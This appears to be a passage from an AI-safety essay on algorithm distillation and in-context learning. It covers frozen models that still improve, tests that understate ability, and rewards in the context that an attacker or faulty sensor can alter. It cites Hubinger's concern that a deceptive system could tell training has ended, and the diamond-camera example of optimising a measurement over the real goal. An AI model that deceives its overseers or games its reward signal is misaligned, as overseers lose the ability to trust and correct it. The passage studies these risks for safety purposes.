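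When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that no single solution exists. When the prompt also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. Conditioning on the added context changed which document the model predicted, but it didn't make the report's claim true.

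Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the easiest objective they know of to instil in a model, because it is so simple. They also warn that if people know only that a model was trained on prediction, there is nothing they can safely do with it, because it could behave in any way outside the training distribution. In their account, a pure predictor wouldn't take over computers to improve its predictions "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". They therefore consider it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict an AI system. AD does this on a small scale, since it continues a context that resembles the log of a learning AI.

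A model can improve at a task even when its weights are frozen. AD's return can rise from near zero to near the optimum over many episodes with the same weights, so developers who test a model and then freeze it can't assume that its abilities will stay as they were. The gains were much smaller on the more varied XLand-MiniGrid tasks, so the experiments give no reason to expect unlimited growth.

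A second consequence is that a short test starting from an empty context can miss what the model is able to learn. By the rough estimate given earlier, an agent that wanders in Dark Room reaches a given corner in about one episode in a hundred, so a ten-episode test with the goal in that corner would miss the ability about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent would almost certainly find the goal, and if it kept returning there, it would earn 13 per episode. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) list a longer running time and a larger store of memories among the differences between training and use that are hard to remove. They worried that a deceptive system could use such differences to recognise that training had ended, but the differences matter even for a model that is not deceptive.

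A test can also understate ability if the context looks like a beginner's work. Demski expects that if GPT-3's prompt contains spelling or reasoning mistakes, it will make similar ones even when it could do better. AD showed a related effect when its context was pre-filled, reaching good play sooner if the record came from a better policy. Evaluators would need to test with long histories and strong demonstrations as well as empty contexts.

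If developers put a demonstration of safe behaviour at the start of AD's context as a safeguard, new steps will eventually push it out. A compressed memory such as Recurrent AD's could keep the demonstration for longer, but its summary vectors would be much harder for a person to inspect than a log of steps.

The third consequence is that the rewards in the context determine what the model gets better at, and changing them requires no access to the weights. If a faulty sensor or an attacker records a reward in the wrong Dark Room cell, the model will learn to go there, and developers will have no training step to review. Rewards appear to influence language models less, at least in the copying experiments, where the presence of an attempt mattered more than its score.

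A reward in the context is an observation that records what some program measured, and Hubinger and colleagues (2023) describe a problem with conditioning a model on observations. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, so the prediction can't reveal the theft. A user can condition the model only on what the camera shows, not on whether the diamond is still there. Similarly, a model that learns from rewards in its context will get better at whatever raises the measurement, even where this differs from the task the developers had in mind.
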